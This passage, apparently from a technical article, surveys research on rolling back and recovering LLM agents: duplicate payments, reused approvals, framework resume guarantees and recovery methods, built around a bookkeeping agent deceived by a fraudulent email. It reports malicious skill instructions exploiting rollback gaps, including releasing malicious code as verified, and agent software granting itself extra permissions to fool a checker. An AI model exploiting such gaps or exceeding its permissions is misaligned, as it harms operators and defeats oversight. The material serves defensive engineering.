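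The last failure, *forgotten effects*, caused the second payment to the supplier. It happens when a rollback removes the agent's record of an action without undoing the action.

Capturing every part of the agent at the same moment prevents missing and mismatched state. However, the outside world can still change after the snapshot, and the model may produce different outputs when it runs again.

### How often the failures occur

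To measure the five failures, Wu and colleagues took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which covers Linux commands, databases and a simulated household. They ran each task in five frameworks with the model DeepSeek-v4, a total of 1,735 runs. For each run, they restored a randomly chosen snapshot with the framework's own rollback function and repeated the steps that followed. They tested for divergent replay by repeating those steps three times under the same conditions.

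| Framework | Missing state | Mismatched saved states | Changed outside world | Divergent replay | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

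The differences mostly follow from each framework's recovery boundary. LangGraph and CrewAI often don't save files the agent needs, but what they save comes from the same moment. Hermes and Cline can restore the files and the conversation to different points, which explains their high rates of mismatched state. E2B had neither problem, yet half of its runs diverged when the agent repeated them.

The frameworks take snapshots at different times, so the table is not a ranking of them. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call, which many operators wouldn't do. They attribute CrewAI's zero for a changed outside world to snapshots taken at the start of a task, before the agent depended on anything outside. But elsewhere they say CrewAI takes a snapshot after each completed task.

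Forgotten effects are rare here because few of the tasks make a lasting change through an outside service, so the rate is little help in predicting how often they would occur with an agent that routinely pays invoices.

The random choice of restore point also affects the results. After a crash, an operator would normally restore the latest snapshot, so the agent would repeat fewer steps and less time would have passed since the snapshot. The rates may be lower in that common case. An operator who has discovered an old mistake may need an earlier snapshot than a random choice would provide.

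Wu and colleagues found two causes that developers can address. The first is vague wording in the saved state. They counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on the situation, including "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). An agent that saved a plan to pay everything "due now" would apply it to a different set of invoices a day later. Saving the date would avoid this. The second cause is incomplete instructions. If the saved state doesn't specify what to do next, what counts as success or which software is installed, several next steps may seem reasonable, and small differences in the model's output can determine which one the agent takes.

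### From hazard to harm

These percentages count hazards, since the study treats a difference as relevant if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, whether or not anyone would be harmed. A divergent replay might even find a better solution than the original run.

The researchers picked 30 of the hazards and tried to exploit each one through a malicious set of instructions that the agent had loaded as a skill. All 30 attacks worked. In a more detailed case with Hermes, the agent removed malicious code from a project, and the project then passed a security check. A rollback restored the old files but left the check result in the agent's state, so the agent released the malicious version as verified. The check and the snapshot were both genuine, but they belonged to different versions of the project.

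In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured harm in a related situation. Their agents worked with simulated apps, such as an online shop, by writing short programs that made several changes. Sometimes a program failed partway through, and the agent had to continue with some of its changes already in effect, much like an agent after a rollback, although nobody had restored a snapshot.

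The researchers examined 143 cases in which they could confirm such a partial change from the database and determine whether harm followed. In 30 of them, the agent then did something harmful. It duplicated an effect in 20, deleted unrelated data in four, and made a wrong change in six, such as ordering a product the task didn't call for. The damage remained at the end of all 30 runs. Adjusted for how the researchers drew the sample, the rate of harm is 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Most of these runs used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, so the rate may differ for current ones. Some of the wrong changes may also have been ordinary planning errors unrelated to the failed program.

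A monitor that looks only for repeated calls would miss much of this harm. In the full sample, which also included cases without a confirmed partial change, such a rule found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. It would miss an agent that empties a customer's shopping cart for the first time, because no call is repeated. Finding this kind of damage requires comparing the resulting state with what the task asked for.

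### Repeated payments and reused approvals

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent is rolled back to a point before it made a payment. They used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognizes a repeated transfer by its ID. The framework took a snapshot after the agent had checked the payment but before it sent the money.

| Moment | Agent's state | Bank's records |
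|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Payment checked, not sent | No payment |
| Payment | Payment sent with ID A | Payment A |
| Restore | Payment checked, not sent | Payment A |
| Agent continues | Payment sent with ID B | Payments A and B |

All ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while none of ten runs without a restore did. The bank's protection failed because the rollback had removed the original idempotency key from the agent's context. The agent generated a new key, so the bank treated the request as a new transfer. In Li's tests of idempotency keys, by contrast, the agent still had the original key in its context when it tried again.

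Even without a language model's unpredictability, an ordinary program that created a random payment ID after the snapshot would create a different one after the restore. Before sending the payment, the operator's software should therefore create the ID and save it where the rollback can't remove it.

Rollback can also bring back a used permission. An agent receives permission for one action, such as deleting a particular customer's data. The framework saves a snapshot before the agent uses the permission, so a later restore makes it appear unused. A service that checks only whether the permission is genuine will accept it again, even for a different customer. That happened in both trials by Zheng and colleagues. When the service kept a list of used permissions, it rejected every attempt to reuse one.

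The list also has to survive the rollback, because an operator who rolls back the approval service together with the agent loses the record that would prevent reuse. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

Both tests were small and used simulated services. But Zheng and colleagues also collected public reports from users of 12 agent frameworks and tools, and found problems with repeated or leftover actions in all 12. CrewAI users, for example, reported that emails were sent again. The reports show that such problems occur outside the laboratory, but not how often.

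### Replay or fork

When a restored agent is about to repeat an external action, the operator has two reasonable options. A *replay* returns the recorded result of the original action without carrying it out again. A *fork* lets the agent act again and records this as a different course.

Zheng and colleagues propose a program, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and enforce this choice:

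1. During normal work, it records every irreversible action with its details and result, in a log that a rollback doesn't touch.
2. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log. It ignores details that naturally change, such as IDs and times, and looks at the ones that express a purpose, such as the recipient and the amount.
3. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded result.
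4. If the request differs, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The action can go ahead only as an explicit fork.
5. If the request relies on a used approval, ACRFence warns the agent before the call goes out.

With this system, the restored bookkeeping agent couldn't accidentally pay the fraudster again, because repeating the payment would only return Monday's confirmation. If it tried to pay the supplier's correct account, ACRFence would stop the payment because the recipient was different. The company could then approve it as a fork, knowing that 4,000 euros had already gone to the fraudster.

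The researchers have not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how well the comparison would work. It could be difficult because two invoices from the same supplier may have the same amount. A model that mistakes the second for the first would return the first invoice's confirmation and leave the second unpaid.

Trofimov and Novikov calculated what would have happened in their 30 harmful cases if software had used a simpler way to recognize repeats, comparing the content of each request with earlier ones. An exact comparison would have caught every harmful change in 14 cases, and the loosest comparison in 18. But in 30 cases, even the exact comparison would also have flagged changes that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. In a pilot with 17 cases, having the model label its own operations didn't detectably reduce harm,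 because the model gave repeated operations new labels. A language model that considers the context might do better than exact matching, but it would also make its own errors, and an attacker could mislead it.

### What resuming should guarantee

The frameworks could prevent many of these problems, but they define "resume" differently. According to CrewAI's documentation, completed work won't run again. LlamaIndex Workflows, a framework for multi-step agents, may run earlier code again, so developers must make that code safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to the other gets no error message about this difference.

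Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a common contract with six properties:

| Property | What the framework must do |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Continue from the last saved state, without redoing the work before it |
| Exactly-once effects | Carry out each external effect no more than once on the same course |
| Fork determinism | If someone gives a new answer on a new course, act on that answer |
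| Checkpoint validity | Refuse to save state that breaks the developer's format rules |
| Consume-once | Let each pending approval take effect only once |
| Recovery determinism | Make the same decision about what to rerun whenever the saved records are the same |

A framework that refused every request to resume would satisfy all six, so the contract also requires that a run can eventually finish.

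Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose someone has approved a payment, and the same approval arrives again. It may be a network duplicate, which the framework must ignore. Or an operator may have gone back on purpose to start a new course with the same answer, in which case the framework must act. If the two messages are identical, the framework can't tell them apart, so any fixed rule is wrong in one of the two situations. Choosing at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Khan therefore adds the requirement that a request can carry a mark identifying it as a fork. This would also make ACRFence's task easier, since the operator would state the intention and a model wouldn't have to guess it.

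Khan described the contract in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as states and steps, and had a program check every state the model could reach. The small version, with three tasks, one approval and one crash, has 59 different states, and a larger version with ten tasks has 7.4 million. Neither version violated any of the six properties. Khan then added a machine-checked proof that all six properties hold for any number of tasks.

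If the model breaks the rules by restarting from the first task after a crash, for instance, the checker finds a duplicate effect within four states. Other runs showed that the six properties are largely independent, so a framework can satisfy five and fail the sixth, although part of consume-once follows from exactly-once effects. These results apply to the contract and its reference model and don't prove anything about existing frameworks. Khan also doesn't claim that the list of properties is complete.

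### Tests of five frameworks

Khan tested the framework versions that were current in July 2026, using simple functions in place of a language model so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's choices. The effects were counted in a separate ledger.

| Framework | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Ignores a changed answer, saves invalid state without an error, and reruns finished work after a crash |
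| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Reruns finished steps, despite its documentation |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passes with one recommended design; with another, reruns earlier code as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Causes no duplicates, but can't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passes the few tests that apply to it, and rejects altered state with an error |

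CrewAI's error is hard to see from inside the framework. In the test, one step added 1 to a counter and a later step added 10. The program crashed during the later step, and CrewAI restored it from a snapshot. The counter ended at 11, which is correct, but the ledger showed that the earlier step had run twice. CrewAI had rebuilt the counter from the beginning, repeating the step's external effect. If that step had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice while the saved state looked right. Khan tested CrewAI's *flows*, in which a developer sets the order of the steps, not its teams of agents.

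LangGraph may rerun finished steps when it resumes, depending on how the run was interrupted. It doesn't repeat finished work after waiting for an approval. LangChain says it can also restart after a failure without rerunning finished steps, and this worked when a step reported an error but the program kept running. But when Khan killed the whole program, LangGraph reran a finished task even though its result was in storage.

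LangGraph has the opposite problem to the one Zheng and colleagues found, because it replays when the operator wants a fork. This is serious when a person approves an action, then rolls back to the approval in order to reject it. LangGraph stores the rejection but never uses it, and acts on the earlier approval again. Khan repeated this test with two real models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and LangGraph used the old answer in all 80 runs.

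Approvals can also arrive at the same time, for example when two server processes pick up the same click. LangGraph ignores a second approval that arrives after the run has finished, but not one that arrives while the approved step is still running. When 16 processes delivered one approval together, the approved action ran 16 times, in all ten repetitions and with both databases tested. Afterwards, the saved state may record only one sequence of events, as Khan found with two processes. If a payment request takes two seconds, a second copy of the approval arriving during that time can trigger another payment.

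### What the repair costs

Khan also built REMIT, a layer between LangGraph and its snapshot storage. It rejects invalid state before LangGraph saves it, and it hides the old answer when an operator returns to an approval, so LangGraph has to use the new one. When several processes try to use the same approval at once, REMIT lets the first claim it in the shared database and refuses the others before the action runs. In a test with two computers in different places, LangGraph alone carried out the action twice in all ten repetitions, but only once each time with REMIT.

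Khan's first design checked for a duplicate approval when LangGraph saved it, but by then the action had already run. The check works only when LangGraph reads the saved state, because that is when LangGraph selects what to run.

With REMIT, the running time of the full approval procedure was within 5% of plain LangGraph's on both test systems, although a shorter test took 39% longer on one of them. REMIT's protection against simultaneous approvals is off by default. When it is on, displaying the saved state of a waiting run uses up the run's approval unless the developer marks the request as an inspection, because REMIT can't otherwise distinguish reading the state to display it from reading it to continue the run.

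These repairs don't stop LangGraph from rerunning finished work after a crash, so developers still have to make that work safe to repeat. Khan's proofs for REMIT cover its design and some core functions, but not the complete package.

An operator could instead use a *durable-execution engine*, which is built to continue long-running programs after a crash. Khan ran the same kind of workflow on one of these engines, DBOS, and it passed every test. After the process died, DBOS returned the recorded result of the finished step, and it has an explicit command for starting a fork. However, it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's usual storage to respond to an approval. The delay hardly matters if a person has spent ten minutes deciding, but it adds up in a system that handles thousands of automatic approvals.

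## How far back should an agent be taken, and what should it keep?

Recovering from a mistake requires a snapshot from before it, but restoring an older snapshot loses more good work. In 2000, David Lowell, Subhachandra Chandra and Peter Chen showed that even with an ordinary program, a recovery system can't always both keep the work and avoid the mistake.

### Saving the work without saving the error

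To survive failures that stop it without damaging its data, such as power cuts, a program has to meet the *save-work* condition, which is closely related to output commit. Before the program shows anything to the user, it must save the result of every unpredictable event that influenced the output. The results of unpredictable events in one part of a system must also be saved before another part saves a state that depends on them.

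In other failures, a bug damages the program's data some time before the program crashes. To survive these, the program must also meet the *lose-work* condition: it must not save its state on a *dangerous path*, a stretch of execution that can lead a restored program back to the same crash. A path is less dangerous if something on it is likely to turn out differently next time. For example, a program can safely save before two messages arrive if they could arrive in either order and one order avoids the crash. But a user's input or a full disk will probably be the same on the second try. A snapshot can therefore be useless even if it was taken before the bug did any damage.

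The conditions conflict when a program makes a random choice that leads to a bug, displays output, and then crashes. Save-work requires a snapshot between the choice and the output, while lose-work forbids one there.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers inserted programming errors into a text editor and the database Postgres, and caused about 50 crashes for each type of error. In about 35% of the crashes, the program had saved its state after the error took effect, and none of those runs could recover. Earlier studies of three other programs had found that only 5 to 15% of bugs depend on events that may change on a retry. The rest recur every time, so even the program's starting state is on a dangerous path. Recovery would work for at most 65% of 15%, or about 10% of crashes. This is a rough estimate because it applies bug counts from other programs to these two. Meeting the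 save-work condition alone slowed the tested programs by no more than 12% when they kept their snapshots in fast memory.

This problem is harder for agents because their mistakes rarely cause a crash. The bookkeeping agent worked normally for a day after it stored the false account. If its framework saves after every step, all the snapshots from that day contain the error, and an operator who keeps only the last ten may have none from before it.

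The model's randomness could help, since a restored agent may make a different decision. But the fraudulent email, like the user's input, will still be there after the restore. If the company restores Monday at 09:00 and changes nothing else, the agent may read the email in the inbox and believe it again, so the company must also remove the cause before the agent continues.

Lowell, Chandra and Chen suggest checking data for damage just before saving it, and saving less often. Checking would help agents too, but saving less often means repeating more work after a crash. It is probably better to save often and keep some old snapshots for longer than mistakes usually take to discover.

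### Deciding whether a snapshot is fit to use

Even an intact snapshot may be a bad place to continue from. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent editing a document. Version A passes its checks. The agent then saves version B, which fails a check, and soon afterwards a tool call fails. A system that restores the newest snapshot returns to B, although A is the newest version that passed its checks.

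Zhang and Liu propose that the system should choose a snapshot and a next action together. If *B* is the set of available snapshots, the permitted pairs are

*P* = {(*b*, *r*) : *b* ∈ *B*, current evidence supports *b*, and the rules allow action *r* from *b*}

The system may continue only with a pair from *P*. Otherwise, it has to stop or ask a person. A snapshot's approval can expire. A good snapshot may also have no permitted action, for example when nobody knows whether an earlier payment went through and the next step would repeat it.

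They tested the choice of snapshot in four scripted tasks and in 20 pairs of runs with documents written by a model. In each case, the rules excluded the newest snapshot.

| Test | Snapshot restored | Started from an allowed version | Final result passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tasks | Newest | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Scripted tasks | Newest approved | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Model-written documents | Newest | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
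| Model-written documents | Newest approved | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first column of results follows directly from the rules. The last column is more informative, because every run that started from a bad version still ended with a file that passed. An operator who looked only at the final result would never learn that the system had restored a rejected version. Restoring it did no measurable harm in these tests, because the final check covered exactly the fault that the repair had to fix. But a payment file that contains a false bank account can pass every format check.

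In another test, where both methods chose the same snapshot, Zhang and Liu counted the actions needed to finish an eight-step task that failed at the last step. Starting over took 16 actions, while restoring the snapshot took nine.

A separate experiment with 18 cases tested whether the system could tell when to stop. In six cases the evidence was valid and the system had to continue. It had to stop in the other twelve, six because the approval had expired and six because the outcome of an external action was unknown. The system chose correctly in all 36 runs. However, the researchers supplied the rules and the evidence, and a real operator would first have to work out which snapshots deserve approval.

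In one test, researchers replaced part of the agent's software with a version that gave itself extra permissions. The checking program accepted the run as correct when it took its copy of the rules from the altered software. With a copy saved beforehand, it detected the change, but only after the unauthorized action had taken place. An operator should therefore keep the rules for recovery where the agent can't edit them.

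### AgentRewind: going back with a record of the failure

A restored agent that remembers nothing of its failed attempt may simply repeat it. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent send a note to its earlier self:

1. The system records the context and the workspace files before each call to the model.
2. When the agent gets stuck, it asks for a list of earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each.
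3. It chooses one and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try next.
4. The system restores the context and the files to the same point. It takes earlier answers and tool results from its log, so it doesn't repeat any actions.
5. It adds the new note to the restored context, along with notes from earlier rollbacks, and the agent continues.

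The researchers built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent has to meet together. The agent can't see the full list of checks. Each time it submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it has missed. A run fails after five submissions in a row that miss the same requirement. Zhuang and colleagues compared four methods, with three runs each:

| Method after a failed submission | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
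|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantage over starting with fresh files and notes is less certain for the smaller model and could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind solved 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over.

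One task shows why returning to an intermediate point can be best. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalog some image files, six of them deliberately damaged. It repaired the library correctly, but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. An agent that continued after this mistake could not recreate the files exactly. One that started over got the files back but lost the repairs, and it failed in all 26 further attempts. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalog step, which restored the files and kept the repairs.

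For 50 failed runs, each agent also got another chance from the same state. Agents that could only continue solved 8% of the tasks, while those that could go back solved 30%.

Removing one part of AgentRewind at a time had a large effect on GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

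Restoring the context without the files was worse than never going back, which solved 62.2%. It leaves an inconsistent cut, in which the agent works in a folder with changes that its context doesn't mention. Going back without a note was also worse than never going back. The models ran at temperature zero, so an agent without a note was probably more likely to repeat its mistake until the run ended.

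These results depend on a reliable signal that something is wrong. The benchmark reports every failed submission, but nobody told the bookkeeping agent on Monday that it had paid a fraudster. AgentRewind also restores only workspace files, so it does not undo messages or payments.

### What the record may carry back

The note has to survive the rollback, so it can also bring back what the rollback was meant to remove. It may contain claims that are no longer true. For instance, an agent could note that it has installed a program that is missing from the restored environment.

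*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) addresses this by limiting what the record may contain. The record has separate fields for the goal, general knowledge about the environment, the history of earlier attempts, and the reason the latest attempt failed. No field describes the current state, which the agent has to learn from the restored snapshot. The agent should treat any observation that depended on an undone action as history and check it again.

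Their method also selects the snapshot differently. A request from the agent only starts a review, and a separate model call decides whether to go back. Other reviews take place on a schedule, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem, and become more frequent when the run looks doubtful. If the reviewer chooses rollback, the system narrows the search to the steps *l* to *u* that probably caused the failure and aims for

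*r* = the largest *i* between *l* and *u* for which snapshot *i* no longer contains the cause of the failure

Rolling an agent back to the latest snapshot that is free of the problem's cause keeps as much good work as possible. A method that does this raised the average success rate on three benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points over the compared methods. However, it uses a language model to judge whether a snapshot is free of the cause, and that judgment can be wrong.

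Separate fields help with outdated facts but offer less protection against an attacker. If the bookkeeping agent still believes the fraudulent email when it writes the note, it may record that the supplier has changed banks and that the old account causes delays. That note would look like useful general knowledge and carry the fraud into a clean snapshot. AgentRewind has the same weakness, because the agent that made the mistake writes the note.

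After a suspected attack, a person or a simple program should therefore write the note from the incident log, giving the agent the facts it needs without repeating the attacker's text. For the bookkeeping agent, the note could say that Monday's payment for this invoice went to the wrong recipient, that the invoice is on hold, and that only an employee may change the supplier's bank details. The false account number belongs outside the agent's context, in a list that the payment software checks, because Yao and colleagues found that an agent told to forget something can still reveal it or act on it.

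### Rewind, repair and replay

Restoring a snapshot normally discards everything that happened afterwards, including work that had nothing to do with the mistake. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server built to recover this work. The operator *rewinds* the whole server to an earlier snapshot, *repairs* the cause of the problem, and *replays* what users did after that snapshot.

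A program between the users and the server makes the replay possible by recording each request, such as an incoming message or a command to delete one, before the server handles it. It stores what the user wanted, because the faulty server may have carried out the request wrongly. If a badly configured spam filter discards good messages for a day, the operator can rewind the server, correct the filter and replay the day's mail so that those messages are delivered.

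The replay may contradict what users have already seen. A corrected filter might remove a message that someone has read, for example. The system compares the new results with a record of the old ones and reacts only if something a user saw has changed or disappeared:

- If a message is missing or different, the system puts an explanation in the user's mailbox.
- If a user's folder no longer exists, the system creates a replacement inside a folder called Lost&Found and directs later commands to it.
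- If a user deleted a message after reading it, but its text has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and leave the decision to the user.
- If the server rejected an incoming message, the sender first gets a notice that it will try again for about four hours. During that time, the operator can fix the fault and deliver the message. Once the final rejection has gone out, the replay doesn't deliver it, because the sender may already have reacted.

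Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated mail traffic for 10,000 users. The system added 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because the system copied the old files forward so that the operator could undo the rewind. Replaying half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes. Meanwhile, users could read their mail but not change it, and new messages waited in a queue.

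The storage system allowed only 31 snapshots, so the program kept as many as 20 from the past day and fewer from earlier days, going back up to a month. An agent's operator could use the same schedule to guard against errors that people notice late.

Replaying an agent's work is less predictable because the model may respond differently to the same request. But the log should still record what people wanted. If an employee asked the agent to pay an invoice, the log should contain that request and the invoice number, because replaying the agent's own command would send the money to the false account again.

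### Undoing only what depended on the error

Replaying everything repeats a lot of work that the error never affected. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes Retro, a system from 2010 that repairs a computer after an attack. While the computer is running, Retro records which actions read or changed which data. The resulting graph connects the attacker's actions to everything they influenced. Retro reverses the direct effects of the attack, then repeats the legitimate actions that depended on them, leaving everything else as it is.

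An attack can also spread to other computers. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extends Retro to several machines but describes only an early prototype. DARE has to follow dependencies across the network, repair connections, and deal with programs that have been running since before the attack.

Several recent methods apply the idea to agents. *DeepRewind* (2026) covers research agents that settle on a conclusion too early. It records which claims, plans and draft passages depend on the conclusion, and retracts only those if later evidence refutes it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) starts from a memory record known to be wrong and traces the steps that used it. Before undoing a step, it checks whether trusted evidence independently supports that step. For example, a payment that relied on the false record might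 also match a signed contract, and would then need no correction. The method can't undo irreversible external effects.

Repeating the affected steps could cause new effects outside the system. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues only simulate actions that have outside effects during the replay, and use the ID of each original call to prevent the call from being executed again.

As with memory records, an error can survive if the record of dependencies is missing a link. Restoring everything is safer when little time has passed since the error, or when nobody can determine what it influenced. Selective undo becomes more attractive as more good work accumulates after the error.

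### A recovery plan for the bookkeeping agent

The company discovers the fraud on Tuesday, about a day after the email. That is early enough to restore the agent's own parts completely. The plan below assumes that the ledger is in a shared database and that employees have added 40 invoices to it since Monday morning.

Before restoring anything, the company asks its bank to recall the 4,000 euros, because any delay gives the fraudster more time to move the money. It also stops the agent, the nightly training job and all scheduled payments. It then copies the current state, including adapter 8, memory 413, workspace 89 and the transcripts, so that it can investigate the fraud and restore this state if the recovery goes wrong.

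The memory and the workspace did not change between 09:00 and 10:00, when the email arrived. So if the framework saved the context after every turn, the company can restore the context from the last turn before the email and keep an hour of conversation. The restored state is the latest consistent one without the false account.

| Part | State on Tuesday | State after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 8 | 7, with new KV caches |
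| Memory | 413 | The contents of 412, saved as version 414 |
| Workspace | 89 | The contents of 88, saved as version 90 |
| Context | Includes the email and the payment | The last turn before the email, plus a note about the incident |
| Shared ledger | Includes 40 new invoices | Unchanged, apart from corrections to the agent's entries since the email |
| Inbox | Includes the fraudulent email | Unchanged, with that email moved where the agent can't read it |

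The company corrects the agent's later ledger entries because they would otherwise record work that the restored agent hasn't done. To remove the cause of the mistake, the company also has an employee confirm the supplier's account by calling a number already on file, and it sets the payment software to reject any unconfirmed account.

Next, the company reapplies the legitimate work:

- The employees' 40 invoices are already in the ledger, so they need no replay.
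- An employee compares workspaces 88 and 89 and copies over any correct changes from the agent's Monday edit.
- The company sends the agent any requests from Monday and Tuesday that still need an answer. If the agent has already replied to a customer, an employee checks the reply, and the agent gets a record of what it sent.
- The nightly job trains adapter 9 from adapter 7, using only transcripts that the false account can't have influenced.

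Some records must stay current whatever the company restores:

| Record | What could happen if the company rolled it back |
|---|---|
| Payments sent, with recipients and idempotency keys | The agent could pay the same invoice again |
| Approvals already used | An old approval could authorize another payment |
| Incident log | The company could lose its evidence and the reason for the rollback |
| Blocked accounts and withdrawn permissions | The fraudster's account could become acceptable again |
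| Latest version numbers | Old and new versions could share a number |

These records belong in storage that agent rollbacks don't affect. The agent's software can add entries, but neither it nor the agent can change or delete old ones. If an entry is wrong, an employee adds a correction. Zhang and Liu's system likewise keeps its count of attempted actions outside the state it restores, so a rollback can't reset the count and allow extra retries.

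The ledger needs one entry for the company's claim to the 4,000 euros sent to the fraudster and another for the supplier's genuine invoice, which is still unpaid. An employee approves the second payment, to the confirmed account and under a new key. If the bank can't recover the first payment, the company has paid 8,000 euros for a 4,000-euro invoice and has to bear the loss or claim it from an insurer.

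The agent can go back to entering invoices and answering questions as soon as an employee has checked the restored parts, even if the bank hasn't answered yet. The company keeps blocking the agent's payments until the payment software has rejected a test order to an unconfirmed account and an employee has compared every payment since Monday at 10:00 with the bank statement.
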